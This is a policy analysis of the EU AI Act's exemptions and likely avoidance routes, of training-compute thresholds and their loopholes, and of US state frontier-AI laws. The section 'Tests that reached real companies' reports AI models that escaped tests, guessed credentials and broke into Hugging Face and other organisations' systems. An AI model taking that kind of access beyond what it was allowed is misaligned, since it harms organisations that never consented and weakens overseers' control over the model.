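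The delay also enlarges the exemption for systems already on the market when the duties begin. Most of these systems will be exempt unless their makers change the design significantly, so companies have 16 more months to release products that qualify.

The filter takes a listed system out of the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, including "by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", a phrase that Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions nearly repeats. The system must also perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepare for an assessment. A program that converts résumés into a common format would probably qualify. A program that scores applicants would not, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk, and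 EU law counts automated evaluation of someone's performance at work as profiling. A recruiter who uses scoring software carefully can keep it outside California's privacy rules, but not outside this part of the AI Act.

Governments wanted a filter because the listed areas would otherwise cover trivial office tools, as Colorado's broad test would. Civil society groups asked negotiators in 2023 to remove it because each provider would judge its own product. Parliament had proposed that providers notify an authority, which could then object. The final text requires providers only to write down their assessment before selling the product, show it to authorities on request, and register in an EU database. Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, blames lobbying by large technology companies and member states for the Act's reliance on self-certification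 and its wide exceptions.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement for providers that rely on the filter, to save companies paperwork, but Parliament and the governments kept it. Registration could partly solve a problem Wright and colleagues had in New York, where they could not tell employers outside the hiring law from employers ignoring it. Outsiders will be able to count the European providers that register, but not those that decide their product was never on the list. Because the duties have not started, nobody can yet measure how often providers use the filter or how often they are right to use it.

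### What the carve-outs protect

The exemption for national security protects the powers of national governments, which have sole responsibility for national security under the EU treaties. The 2021 draft exempted only military systems, and the governments extended the exemption to national security in 2022. It applies to anyone who does national security work, including private contractors. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, acknowledge that some countries have strict rules of their own. A Dutch law of 2017, for instance, requires the intelligence services to use accurate data and trustworthy algorithms.

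But they argue that the treaties did not require such a broad exemption. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2020 that EU law could still apply when telecommunications companies stored data for national security. They add that "national security" has no uniform meaning and that some countries stretch it to cover police intelligence units. If police start using an exempt system against ordinary crime, the Act applies to it, though outsiders are unlikely to learn that a secret system has a new use.

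The Act has two exemptions for research. One covers systems and models developed solely for scientific research, so a commercial model does not qualify even if a university uses it only for experiments. The other covers "any research, testing or development activity" before a system or model reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. Lawmakers wanted to respect the freedom of science and let companies fix their products before selling them.

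The limits of the research exemption are uncertain even for academics. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that a research demo on a public website can count as an AI system under the Act. A hospital might also run an experimental diagnostic tool on live patient data without showing doctors the results. It is unclear whether that counts as testing in real-world conditions, though the patients face little risk until a doctor acts on the tool's output.

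In 2023, GitHub, Hugging Face and other organisations that host or support open-source software asked for lighter rules, arguing that people who publish code for free cannot take on a manufacturer's duties. The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the Act's bans, or have transparency duties, as chatbots do. The exemption for open-source general-purpose models is smaller. Their providers can skip some documentation but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which are identified largely by a training compute threshold.

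Open-source systems lose their exemption if they fall under a ban, so the two bans added in 2026 apply to them too. The bans cover AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Even if the developer intended another use, the bans apply to a system that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images without significant modification.

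### Three tiers of predicted avoision

Yew and colleagues group ways around the Act by how much of it a company hopes to escape. In the first tier, a company tries to stay outside the Act's scope. It might run its AI abroad and have a person there read the output, make a decision and send only the decision to Europe. The company could then argue that nobody had used an AI system's output in the EU. Lawmakers partly foresaw this, and the Act's introductory text covers foreign companies whose output is "intended to be used in the Union". A decision that merely repeats the AI's recommendation is also hard to separate from the AI's output.

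A company might publish a model under a licence it calls open but withhold information or rights that others need to use the model. It would then benefit from the open-source exemption while giving little back to other developers, a practice known as open-washing.

In the third tier, the company accepts that the Act applies but aims for a category with fewer duties. Software for marking schoolwork is high-risk, so its maker might present it as a general-purpose model that schools happen to use. This would work only if the company's sales staff avoided promoting it for marking, because the Act judges a system's intended purpose partly by its promotional materials. A school that repurposes a general system for marking can also become subject to the provider's duties, which would make the product harder to sell to schools.

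All three tiers are still predictions, based mostly on older cases in other fields. The better-known European cases since then fit the taxonomy only partly.

### Open models with conditions

Meta has long described its Llama models as open source, and anyone who accepts the licence can download them. But a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when a Llama version came out must ask Meta for a separate licence. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out such limits for exempt models. They also rule out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, according to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. A Llama model would therefore probably not qualify for the exemption.

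Meta introduced the 700-million limit with Llama 2 in July 2023, before negotiators had agreed on the final Act, and was probably targeting its largest competitors. The exemption also offers little to a company of Meta's size, because it removes only some documentation requirements and does not cover the most powerful models. The "open source" label attracts developers and goodwill with or without the exemption. The guidelines may have excluded restrictive licences before many providers had a reason to use them to claim the exemption, and there is no good public record of a company choosing such a licence for that purpose.

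### Models that Meta withheld from Europe

In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would withhold its next multimodal model, which could handle images as well as text, from the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The terms for Llama 3.2, published that September, did not license the multimodal models to people living in the EU or companies based there. Europeans could still use products that other firms had built on these models. Meta attached the same exclusion to Llama 4 in April 2025.

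An exclusion of this kind can keep a provider outside the AI Act. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide by the law firm Weil, advises American companies that want to stay out of scope to exclude EU use in their contracts. But the evidence suggests Meta was mainly worried about privacy law. A few weeks before its announcement, the Irish privacy regulator had asked it to delay training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts, and Axios reported that the GDPR was the obstacle.

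Meta's other releases support that explanation. In the same month as the announcement, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a text-only model, in Europe. It was several times larger than the multimodal models Meta later withheld, and the AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models depend largely on the computing power used in training. If Meta had been avoiding the AI Act, it would have had more reason to withhold the large text model.

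The Act still gives European users some protection after Meta's withdrawal. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a model's maker clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU can become the model's provider. The company must then document a model it did not train, and may have to ask Meta for the details.

### Live and later face recognition in Hungary

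The Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Even then, national law must allow it and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance.

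Police may identify people from recordings after the event. This counts as a high-risk use, so most of the related duties do not begin until December 2027. Wachter thinks lawmakers should have banned later identification too, and reports that France led the resistance to stricter limits on police use of biometrics, perhaps because it wanted AI-based security at the 2024 Olympics. Police have a stronger case for later identification than for live scanning, because they can limit a search to footage of a particular crime instead of checking everyone who walks past.

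A police force could try to avoid the ban by waiting ten minutes before running each search. The definition of a live system therefore covers "limited short delays in order to avoid circumvention". The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 suggest that a delay becomes significant, at the latest, once the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them.

A Hungarian law soon raised the question of where this line falls. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament prohibited assemblies that break its ban on showing homosexuality to minors, a measure aimed at the Budapest Pride march. It also let police use face recognition to identify attendees, who could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Police send pictures to a state forensic institute, which compares them with official photographs.

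If this is live identification, it is clearly illegal, because attending a banned march is a minor offence and fits none of the three exceptions. Digital rights groups argued that it could be live, since the institute might return a name while the march was still going on. The counterargument is that the police send still pictures for a separate search, as they would after a burglary. Under the guidelines, the answer could differ between marchers, because identifying a woman while she was still marching would break the ban on live identification, but searching the same picture a week later would not.

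The difference between live and later searches matters less to someone deciding whether to march. The Act's introductory text says one reason for restricting live systems is that fear of constant surveillance may keep people away from assemblies. A fine that arrives by post a month later could deter them just as much. The distinction makes more sense if the main worry is that police might stop the wrong person, because a later search leaves time to check the match.

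Budapest Pride went ahead on 28 June 2025, with more than 100,000 people attending by many estimates. Police later said they would not act against participants, and there is no good public record of face searches on the marchers. Hungary also does not seem to have designed its procedure around the AI Act, since its police had been sending pictures to the institute for years before the Act existed.

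### Tests that reached real companies

The most important dispute over the Act in 2026 concerned its exemption for testing. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. In September Google reported that one of its Gemini models had got into three companies' systems after finding information online and guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). In an assessment of its own cases that month, Anthropic said it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

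The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The dispute is about whether the duties apply to a model during a test.

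Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. The wording supports his view well. The Act exempts such activity before release, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market or into service.

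The exception for real-world testing fits this accident poorly, even though Hugging Face is part of the real world. The Act defines such testing as the temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to collect data and check that the system complies. That could describe a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool on patients, but not a company that believes it is running a simulation.

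The Commission takes a wider view and told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its main training run. On this view, a company cannot wait until release to consider loss of control, because some of the danger arises earlier. But if a model never reaches the market, it is unclear when, if ever, the Act began to apply to it. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites the finding in OpenAI's technical report that a research model the company used only internally played the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. Lawyers also disagree about whether a company's own use of a model can count as putting it into service, and *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines both sides.

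An unnamed Commission official made a narrower argument, reported in the Chinese-language news article *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026). The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during the testing phase, but that the Act could apply once a model had escaped and affected the EU market, as one did when it entered Hugging Face, which serves European customers. But whether the Act applies depends mostly on whether a company has supplied a product in the EU, and breaking into a supplier's computers supplies nothing to its customers.

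People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could also support a case for failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). This is probably the Commission's best argument if the tested model, or a closely related one, was already on sale in Europe. The provider then had duties for that model regardless of its internal research, and tests of a released model do not come "prior to" its release. The argument is much weaker for a research model with no released version.

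The carve-out has a good purpose even in these cases. The Act requires providers of the most powerful models to test them against attack, and a provider that risked a fine whenever a test went wrong might test less or report less. Both companies disclosed the incidents themselves. But the organisations whose systems the models entered had not agreed to take part in the research, and protecting outsiders is an obvious reason for excluding real-world tests from the carve-out. These organisations can also rely on other laws, because research under the carve-out must still comply with the rest of EU law. Gori noted that under the EU's product liability rules a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will, and he questioned whether that should be enough for AI, or whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent it.

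On the available evidence, none of this is avoision. The laboratories were testing their models for ordinary reasons, and there is no sign that any of them labelled commercial work as research to stay outside the Act. It is unknown whether OpenAI or Anthropic will rely on the exemption.

The Commission had already begun to treat escapes from testing as within its authority. Soares reports that it acknowledged OpenAI's failure to file a required report about an incident in May, when models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software written in the Ruby language. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 25 November Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed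 that each company had received two requests and answered both. In the second, the Office asked how many incidents there had been, how many had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. Regnier would not publish the numbers.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it was still assessing their replies. As of 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings or found either company in breach.

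Even a ruling in the Commission's favour might not give it suitable powers. Besides fining a company, the AI Office can restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled, but these measures have little effect on a model that nobody in the EU can buy. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could also say it had shut down the model and moved to another. He suggested that regulators spell out what they could require of a company during testing, such as limiting a model's internet access until the company has fixed its safety problems.

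## Training-compute thresholds, 2023 to 2026

The duties that the Commission hopes to enforce against OpenAI and Anthropic apply only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 floating-point operations. American officials and legislators have used similar thresholds since 2023. These thresholds apply to training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model, because nobody can measure in advance how dangerous the finished model will be. A developer can therefore make a model more capable by other means and stay below the thresholds.

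### Why lawmakers counted operations

A developer trains a language model by running text through it and adjusting its parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output. The work grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission gives an approximation for many standard language models:

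C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.8×10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU's line.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues for regulating by training compute. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and how well a model predicts text, and models that predict better tend to be more capable. Developers also have to estimate compute before a large training run, because they book thousands of chips for it, so a regulator can ask for precautions while the model is still in training. Tests of dangerous skills can be run only once there is a model to test. A developer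 might also lower a model's score on one particular test without making the model much weaker, whereas cutting training compute generally makes the model less capable.

A company that rents out computers can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or code. Training with more compute also costs more. Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for a final training run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, using what they call an optimistic price. A high threshold therefore leaves out universities and most start-ups without an explicit exemption.

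### The American and European lines

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required a company developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to notify the government, describe how it protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. The threshold was only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Both thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department defined its own conditions. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

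The EU's threshold is one-tenth of the order's general threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed it or will cross it. The provider must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and guard against theft. Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption, so a provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced. It cannot base that argument on its safety measures, and its duties continue until the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

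| Rule | Line in operations | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 1047 | 10^26 and a cost above $100 million | Safety duties for developers | Vetoed in September 2024 |
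| US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese technology | 10^25, or 10^24 for biological models | Ban on certain investments | In effect since January 2025 |
| The same Treasury rule | 10^23 | Notice to the Treasury | In effect since January 2025 |

*Beyond FLOPs*, a commentary by the Cravath lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, includes the Treasury rule in its survey of American thresholds.

### California's separate test for fine-tuned models

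California's SB 1047 would have covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It would also have covered a model made by fine-tuning an already covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model, usually on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of data. The second test would not have applied to a model that started below the first test's thresholds, however much fine-tuning followed.

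The cost condition would have raised the effective compute threshold over time. At Heim and Koessler's price, $100 million buys about 1.4×10^26 operations, so a model could pass 10^26 and still cost too little to be covered. They also report that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so two years later $100 million would buy nearly 3×10^26 operations.

A May 2024 draft also covered models that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have included equally capable models trained with fewer operations, but developers would have had to predict a model's performance to know whether the law applied. Legislators later replaced this wording with the simpler numerical thresholds.

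Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, objecting that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which also sets its training-compute threshold at 10^26 operations but places its heavier duties only on companies with revenue above a set amount.

### Four ways to gain ability below a line

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) identify four techniques that could make a model more capable without taking it over a training-compute threshold. They estimate how much training compute each technique saves and propose corrections, but warn that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure such savings.

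Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, and it changes a model's manner or its skill at particular tasks more than its general ability. A developer that fine-tuned on general data at a much larger scale would in effect be continuing the original training. To separate the two, Pistillo and Villalobos look for the smallest amount of extra training that brings a detectable general improvement. In a well-known set of experiments from 2022, a model's prediction error fell roughly in proportion to C^(−0.15). The error also varied by about 1 per cent by chance, so they ask for a fall of 2 per cent. The compute needed for that, as a multiple of the original, is

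0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4 per cent more. They round this up to 15 per cent and would count fine-tuning only above that level. The calculation assumes that fine-tuning improves a model at the same rate as more of the original training would. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute, so their test would miss some important changes.

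The second technique is reuse. Its best-known form is distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten. For distillation, this is their least well-supported figure, because it rests largely on distilled models being about a tenth of the size of their teachers, and smaller models are often less capable. When they compare models of equal performance, the best distilled ones needed 60 per cent less compute, a reduction by a factor of 2.5. Some of their other evidence comes from programs that learn by trial and reward, and may not apply to language models.

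A developer can also enlarge a trained model by adding parameters and training it further. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch because part of it is already trained. Reported savings range from 20 to 76 per cent.

Finally, a developer can use more compute at inference, when the model answers requests. The model might write a hundred answers and keep the best, or reason at length before replying. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request can substitute for about 100 times as much training compute. They think far larger increases still help in mathematics and coding.

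| Technique | Correction that Pistillo and Villalobos propose | How the Commission counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count it above 15 per cent of the original training | Counts all of it if the same provider does it |
| Distillation and other reuse | Cover the new model if its teacher is over the line, or lower the line tenfold | Leaves out the training of a distillation teacher |
| Enlarging a model | Lower the line to a half, or to a fifth as a precaution | Counts the old training and the new |
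| More compute at the time of use | Add the equivalent amount of training | Does not count it |

The Commission settled its method in July 2025, about five months after Pistillo and Villalobos wrote. As a general rule, a provider must add up all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If the provider uses another model to generate private training data, it must include that compute, even for data it then throws away. It may leave out compute spent on safety testing, failed experiments and generating data that anyone can download.

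These rules treat two kinds of reuse differently. Suppose a company has a model that took 8×10^25 operations to train. If it copies the parameters into a new model and trains that for another 6×10^24, the total is 8.6×10^25, far above the EU's threshold. If it instead uses the old model only as a teacher, with 10^24 operations to generate private text and 6×10^24 to train the new model, the total is 7×10^24 and the presumption does not apply. There is a fair reason to leave out the teacher's training, since counting it would give a small and perhaps mediocre model the same total as a giant one. But the total then gives little information about a small model that is almost as good as its teacher.

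Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law-firm note, points out that the EU's AI Act has a second test, under which a model has systemic risk if its abilities match those of the most advanced models, whatever its training compute. This test is difficult to apply because somebody has to measure those abilities. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, the version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 dealt with distillation directly by covering models distilled from covered ones.

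Compute used when a model runs is harder to include in a threshold, because the developer may not know how much a customer will use on each request. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a threshold including this compute would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself, and suggests adding a second, lower threshold for some systems. The paper also notes that adding compute at this stage has limits, since someone who gave a model of GPT-4's level 100,000 times the usual amount might be unable to make good use of most of it. Pistillo and Villalobos think the high cost per request may also make adding compute this way unattractive to developers trying to avoid a law.

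*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty ways to monitor or control AI at the time of use. Some commercial technology already exists for fifteen, but Ansari rates none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

### One model under five counting rules

A hypothetical developer trains a model with 6×10^25 operations and then fine-tunes it with 5×10^25, spending well over $100 million in all. Whether a law covers the resulting model depends on how the law counts the operations used in training and fine-tuning.

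| Rule | Amount counted | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Line of 10^26, first run only | 6×10^25 | No |
| Line of 10^26, both stages | 1.1×10^26 | Yes |
| SB 1047 | 6×10^25 | No |
| Line of 10^26 with the 15 per cent test | 1.1×10^26 | Yes |
| EU line of 10^25, both stages | 1.1×10^26 | Yes, already during the first run |

The fine-tuning would have been large enough for SB 1047's second test, but that test applied only to models the bill already covered. If the first run had used slightly more than 10^26 operations, the same fine-tuning would have created a second covered model. The 2023 order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted, so lawyers could have defended the reading in either of the first two rows.

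Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the compute used in the first training run. They argue that scaling laws describe that stage, that fine-tuning usually added very little to the total, and that measuring every fine-tuned version of a model would be a burden. Apart from one small robotics model, the most fine-tuning they knew of used about 14 per cent as much compute as the first run. In this example the figure is 83 per cent, so a rule that ignored fine-tuning would miss nearly half the total. Their recommendation suits laws only as long as fine-tuning stays small.

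### When a modifier becomes a provider

The calculation changes if a different company does the fine-tuning. By the end of 2024, the Hugging Face platform listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Meta's Llama models, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. If everyone who modified a model had a provider's duties, small firms and hobbyists would have to document models they did not build.

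The Commission's guidelines therefore treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The company's documentation only has to cover the modification. If the original had systemic risk, the modified model has it too, and the company must notify the Commission and assess the risks. The Commission reasoned that the original provider could not be expected to foresee the effects of such a large change. It set the threshold relative to the original model's compute because running the same data through a larger model takes more compute. It acknowledged that few modifications yet reach the threshold.

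For the model above, a third of the original training compute is 2×10^25 operations. A second company that fine-tuned the model with 5×10^25 operations would become its provider. A company that used 1.9×10^25 would not, although a new model trained from scratch with that amount would be well over the EU's line for systemic risk. The modifier has fewer duties because the original provider has already assessed the model and remains responsible for it. This works well when the original provider controls access to the model, but less well for an open-weight model, whose original provider may never learn who modified it.

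The threshold also changes if the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took. For a model with systemic risk, the Commission then uses a third of 10^25, about 3.3×10^24. A company that used 5×10^24 to modify our example would be above the threshold only if it did not know the original figure. Modifiers therefore have a reason to ask suppliers for the figure, and suppliers that keep it secret make their models more burdensome to adapt.

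### Has anyone stopped short of a line because of the law?

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn suggest that developers might train models only up to a threshold to avoid regulation, which would leave the models more error-prone than necessary. In 2024, Wachter made a similar prediction about the EU's threshold. Neither Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn nor Pistillo and Villalobos name a developer that has done this.

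The incentive to stay below a threshold should be strongest for a developer that would only just cross it. Under the scaling relationship above, a company that planned to use 1.1×10^25 operations and stopped at 10^25 would raise its model's prediction error by about 1.4 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from chance. If it had planned to use 4×10^25, stopping at 10^25 would raise the error by 23 per cent. French employers near 50 workers faced the same choice in Garicano and colleagues' model. Heim and Koessler's argument that training compute is hard to reduce is therefore strong for leading developers but weak for those near a threshold.

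Few leading developers stay near a threshold for long, because the compute used to train the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote. In mid-2024 they could name four models that had crossed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP or probably had, and thought there might be a handful more. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 at the end of that year. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass it in the coming months. Developers in general are not avoiding the EU's threshold, though these counts don't show whether a few companies stopped short of it.

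Some strong models fall below the threshold for reasons that have little to do with European law. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the Commission's formula, applied to the parameters in use, gives about 3.3×10^24 operations. American export controls had limited Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, which was reason enough to economise on compute. Developers also have a financial reason to train more efficiently under any law, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes steady gains in efficiency as the most widely discussed threat to rules of this kind. Distillation and extra compute at the time of use have ordinary commercial purposes too, since distillation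 produces models that are cheaper to run and extra compute produces answers that customers will pay more for.

The laws have also had little time to change anyone's plans. Three weeks before the American order was revoked, Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above its general threshold. The EU gained the power to fine providers only a few months ago. A company that already sells one model above the EU's threshold saves less by keeping its next model below it, because the company can reuse many of its procedures for assessing and reducing risk.

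Outsiders would struggle to spot a developer that stopped short of a threshold. Many companies do not publish their training compute, and the EU accepts estimates with a margin of error of 30 per cent. A developer could therefore honestly estimate 8×10^24 when the true figure was 1.04×10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. As with the French headcounts, the regulated company supplies the figure. Records from the companies that rent out the computers would be a better source.

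*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pushed to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local companies. The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, but by April it had not committed to a change. If it does raise the threshold, researchers will be able to test whether developers had been staying below the old one to avoid the rules, because any that had should soon train models beyond 10^25.

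### A poor measure of risk or a good first filter

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) concludes that the thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker observes that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Known harms such as toxic text and leaks of training data occur in models far below either threshold. Better data and training methods keep making small models stronger. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperforms BLOOM, an older model, with 4.5 per cent as many parameters.

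Hooker also objects that the rules did not specify clearly enough what counts, so developers could manipulate the figure. She cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, the economist who described the boundary problem in banking. The Commission's guidelines have since answered part of this objection for the EU by specifying what to count.

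The comparison between Aya and BLOOM supports Hooker's case less than it seems to. It uses parameter counts, which are a poor guide to training compute. Among the Commission's sample models, one with 600 million parameters took 1.3×10^23 operations, while another with 3.8 billion took 7.5×10^22. The Aya comparison also sets a newer model against an older one. It shows that methods improve over time, so a fixed threshold gradually stops corresponding to a fixed level of ability, but it does not show that a developer can choose to use less compute today and get the same result. Cohere, where Hooker led a research lab, made Aya 23 and has an interest in which models regulators scrutinise. Cohere's policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, recommends adjustable thresholds and clearer counting.

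Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy. It predicts a model's error, which predicts its abilities, which help to predict risk, and each prediction is imprecise. They argue that lawmakers should choose a measure to suit the duty it triggers. Compute is easy to measure, so it can decide who must notify a regulator and test a model, and the test results should then decide which costly precautions the developer must take. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) applies the same reasoning to mistakes. If a registration rule catches a harmless model, its developer does some unnecessary paperwork, but a rule against releasing models would need much better evidence.

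On this view, the important question is whether a dangerous new ability will appear first in a model above the threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a commentary in an AI policy publication, argues that it probably will, because the leading language models have consistently used the most training compute. If a laboratory finds the ability first in its largest model, regulators get a warning before smaller models acquire it. The threshold is much less useful once others can distil the ability into a model far below it.

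The two sides also disagree about how a fixed threshold should change over time. Better methods produce the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But falling compute prices bring more companies above it each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26, which could strain the agencies that have to supervise them. Hooker suggests a threshold that adjusts to cover a set percentage of each year's models, and an index that combines several measures. A percentage would keep the regulator's workload more in proportion to the size of the industry. But a model with abilities that worried lawmakers in 2023 would fall out of scope once enough stronger models existed, even if no one had found a defence against its misuse.

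## Frontier laws that depend on revenue, release and openness, 2025 to 2026

Three American states have adopted the 10^26 threshold since 2025, and each pairs it with a revenue test. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027, and so do the first parts of Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. All three laws also impose some duties when a developer releases a model. A company can therefore train one of the world's most powerful models and have very few duties under these laws if it has little revenue or does not release the model.

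### Two tiers of frontier developer

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are people or companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controller with it. New York and Illinois copied these definitions almost word for word.

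Every frontier developer in California must publish a short report when it releases a new model, tell the state about serious incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and it must not punish safety staff for reporting dangers. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told colleagues that smaller companies would have to disclose "basic high level safety details", according to CalMatters' hearing transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). But apart from any restrictions on the model's use, hardly anything in the short report concerns safety. The rest is the developer's website and contact details, and the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses.

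Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. When a large developer releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators in them.

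In all three states, the clause that sets civil penalties for missing documents and unreported incidents covers only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that ignores the rules on documents and incidents breaks the law but cannot be fined under that clause.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
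| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Reports to the state on risks from in-house use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Statement of who owns the company | None | Every two years | Every year |
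| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

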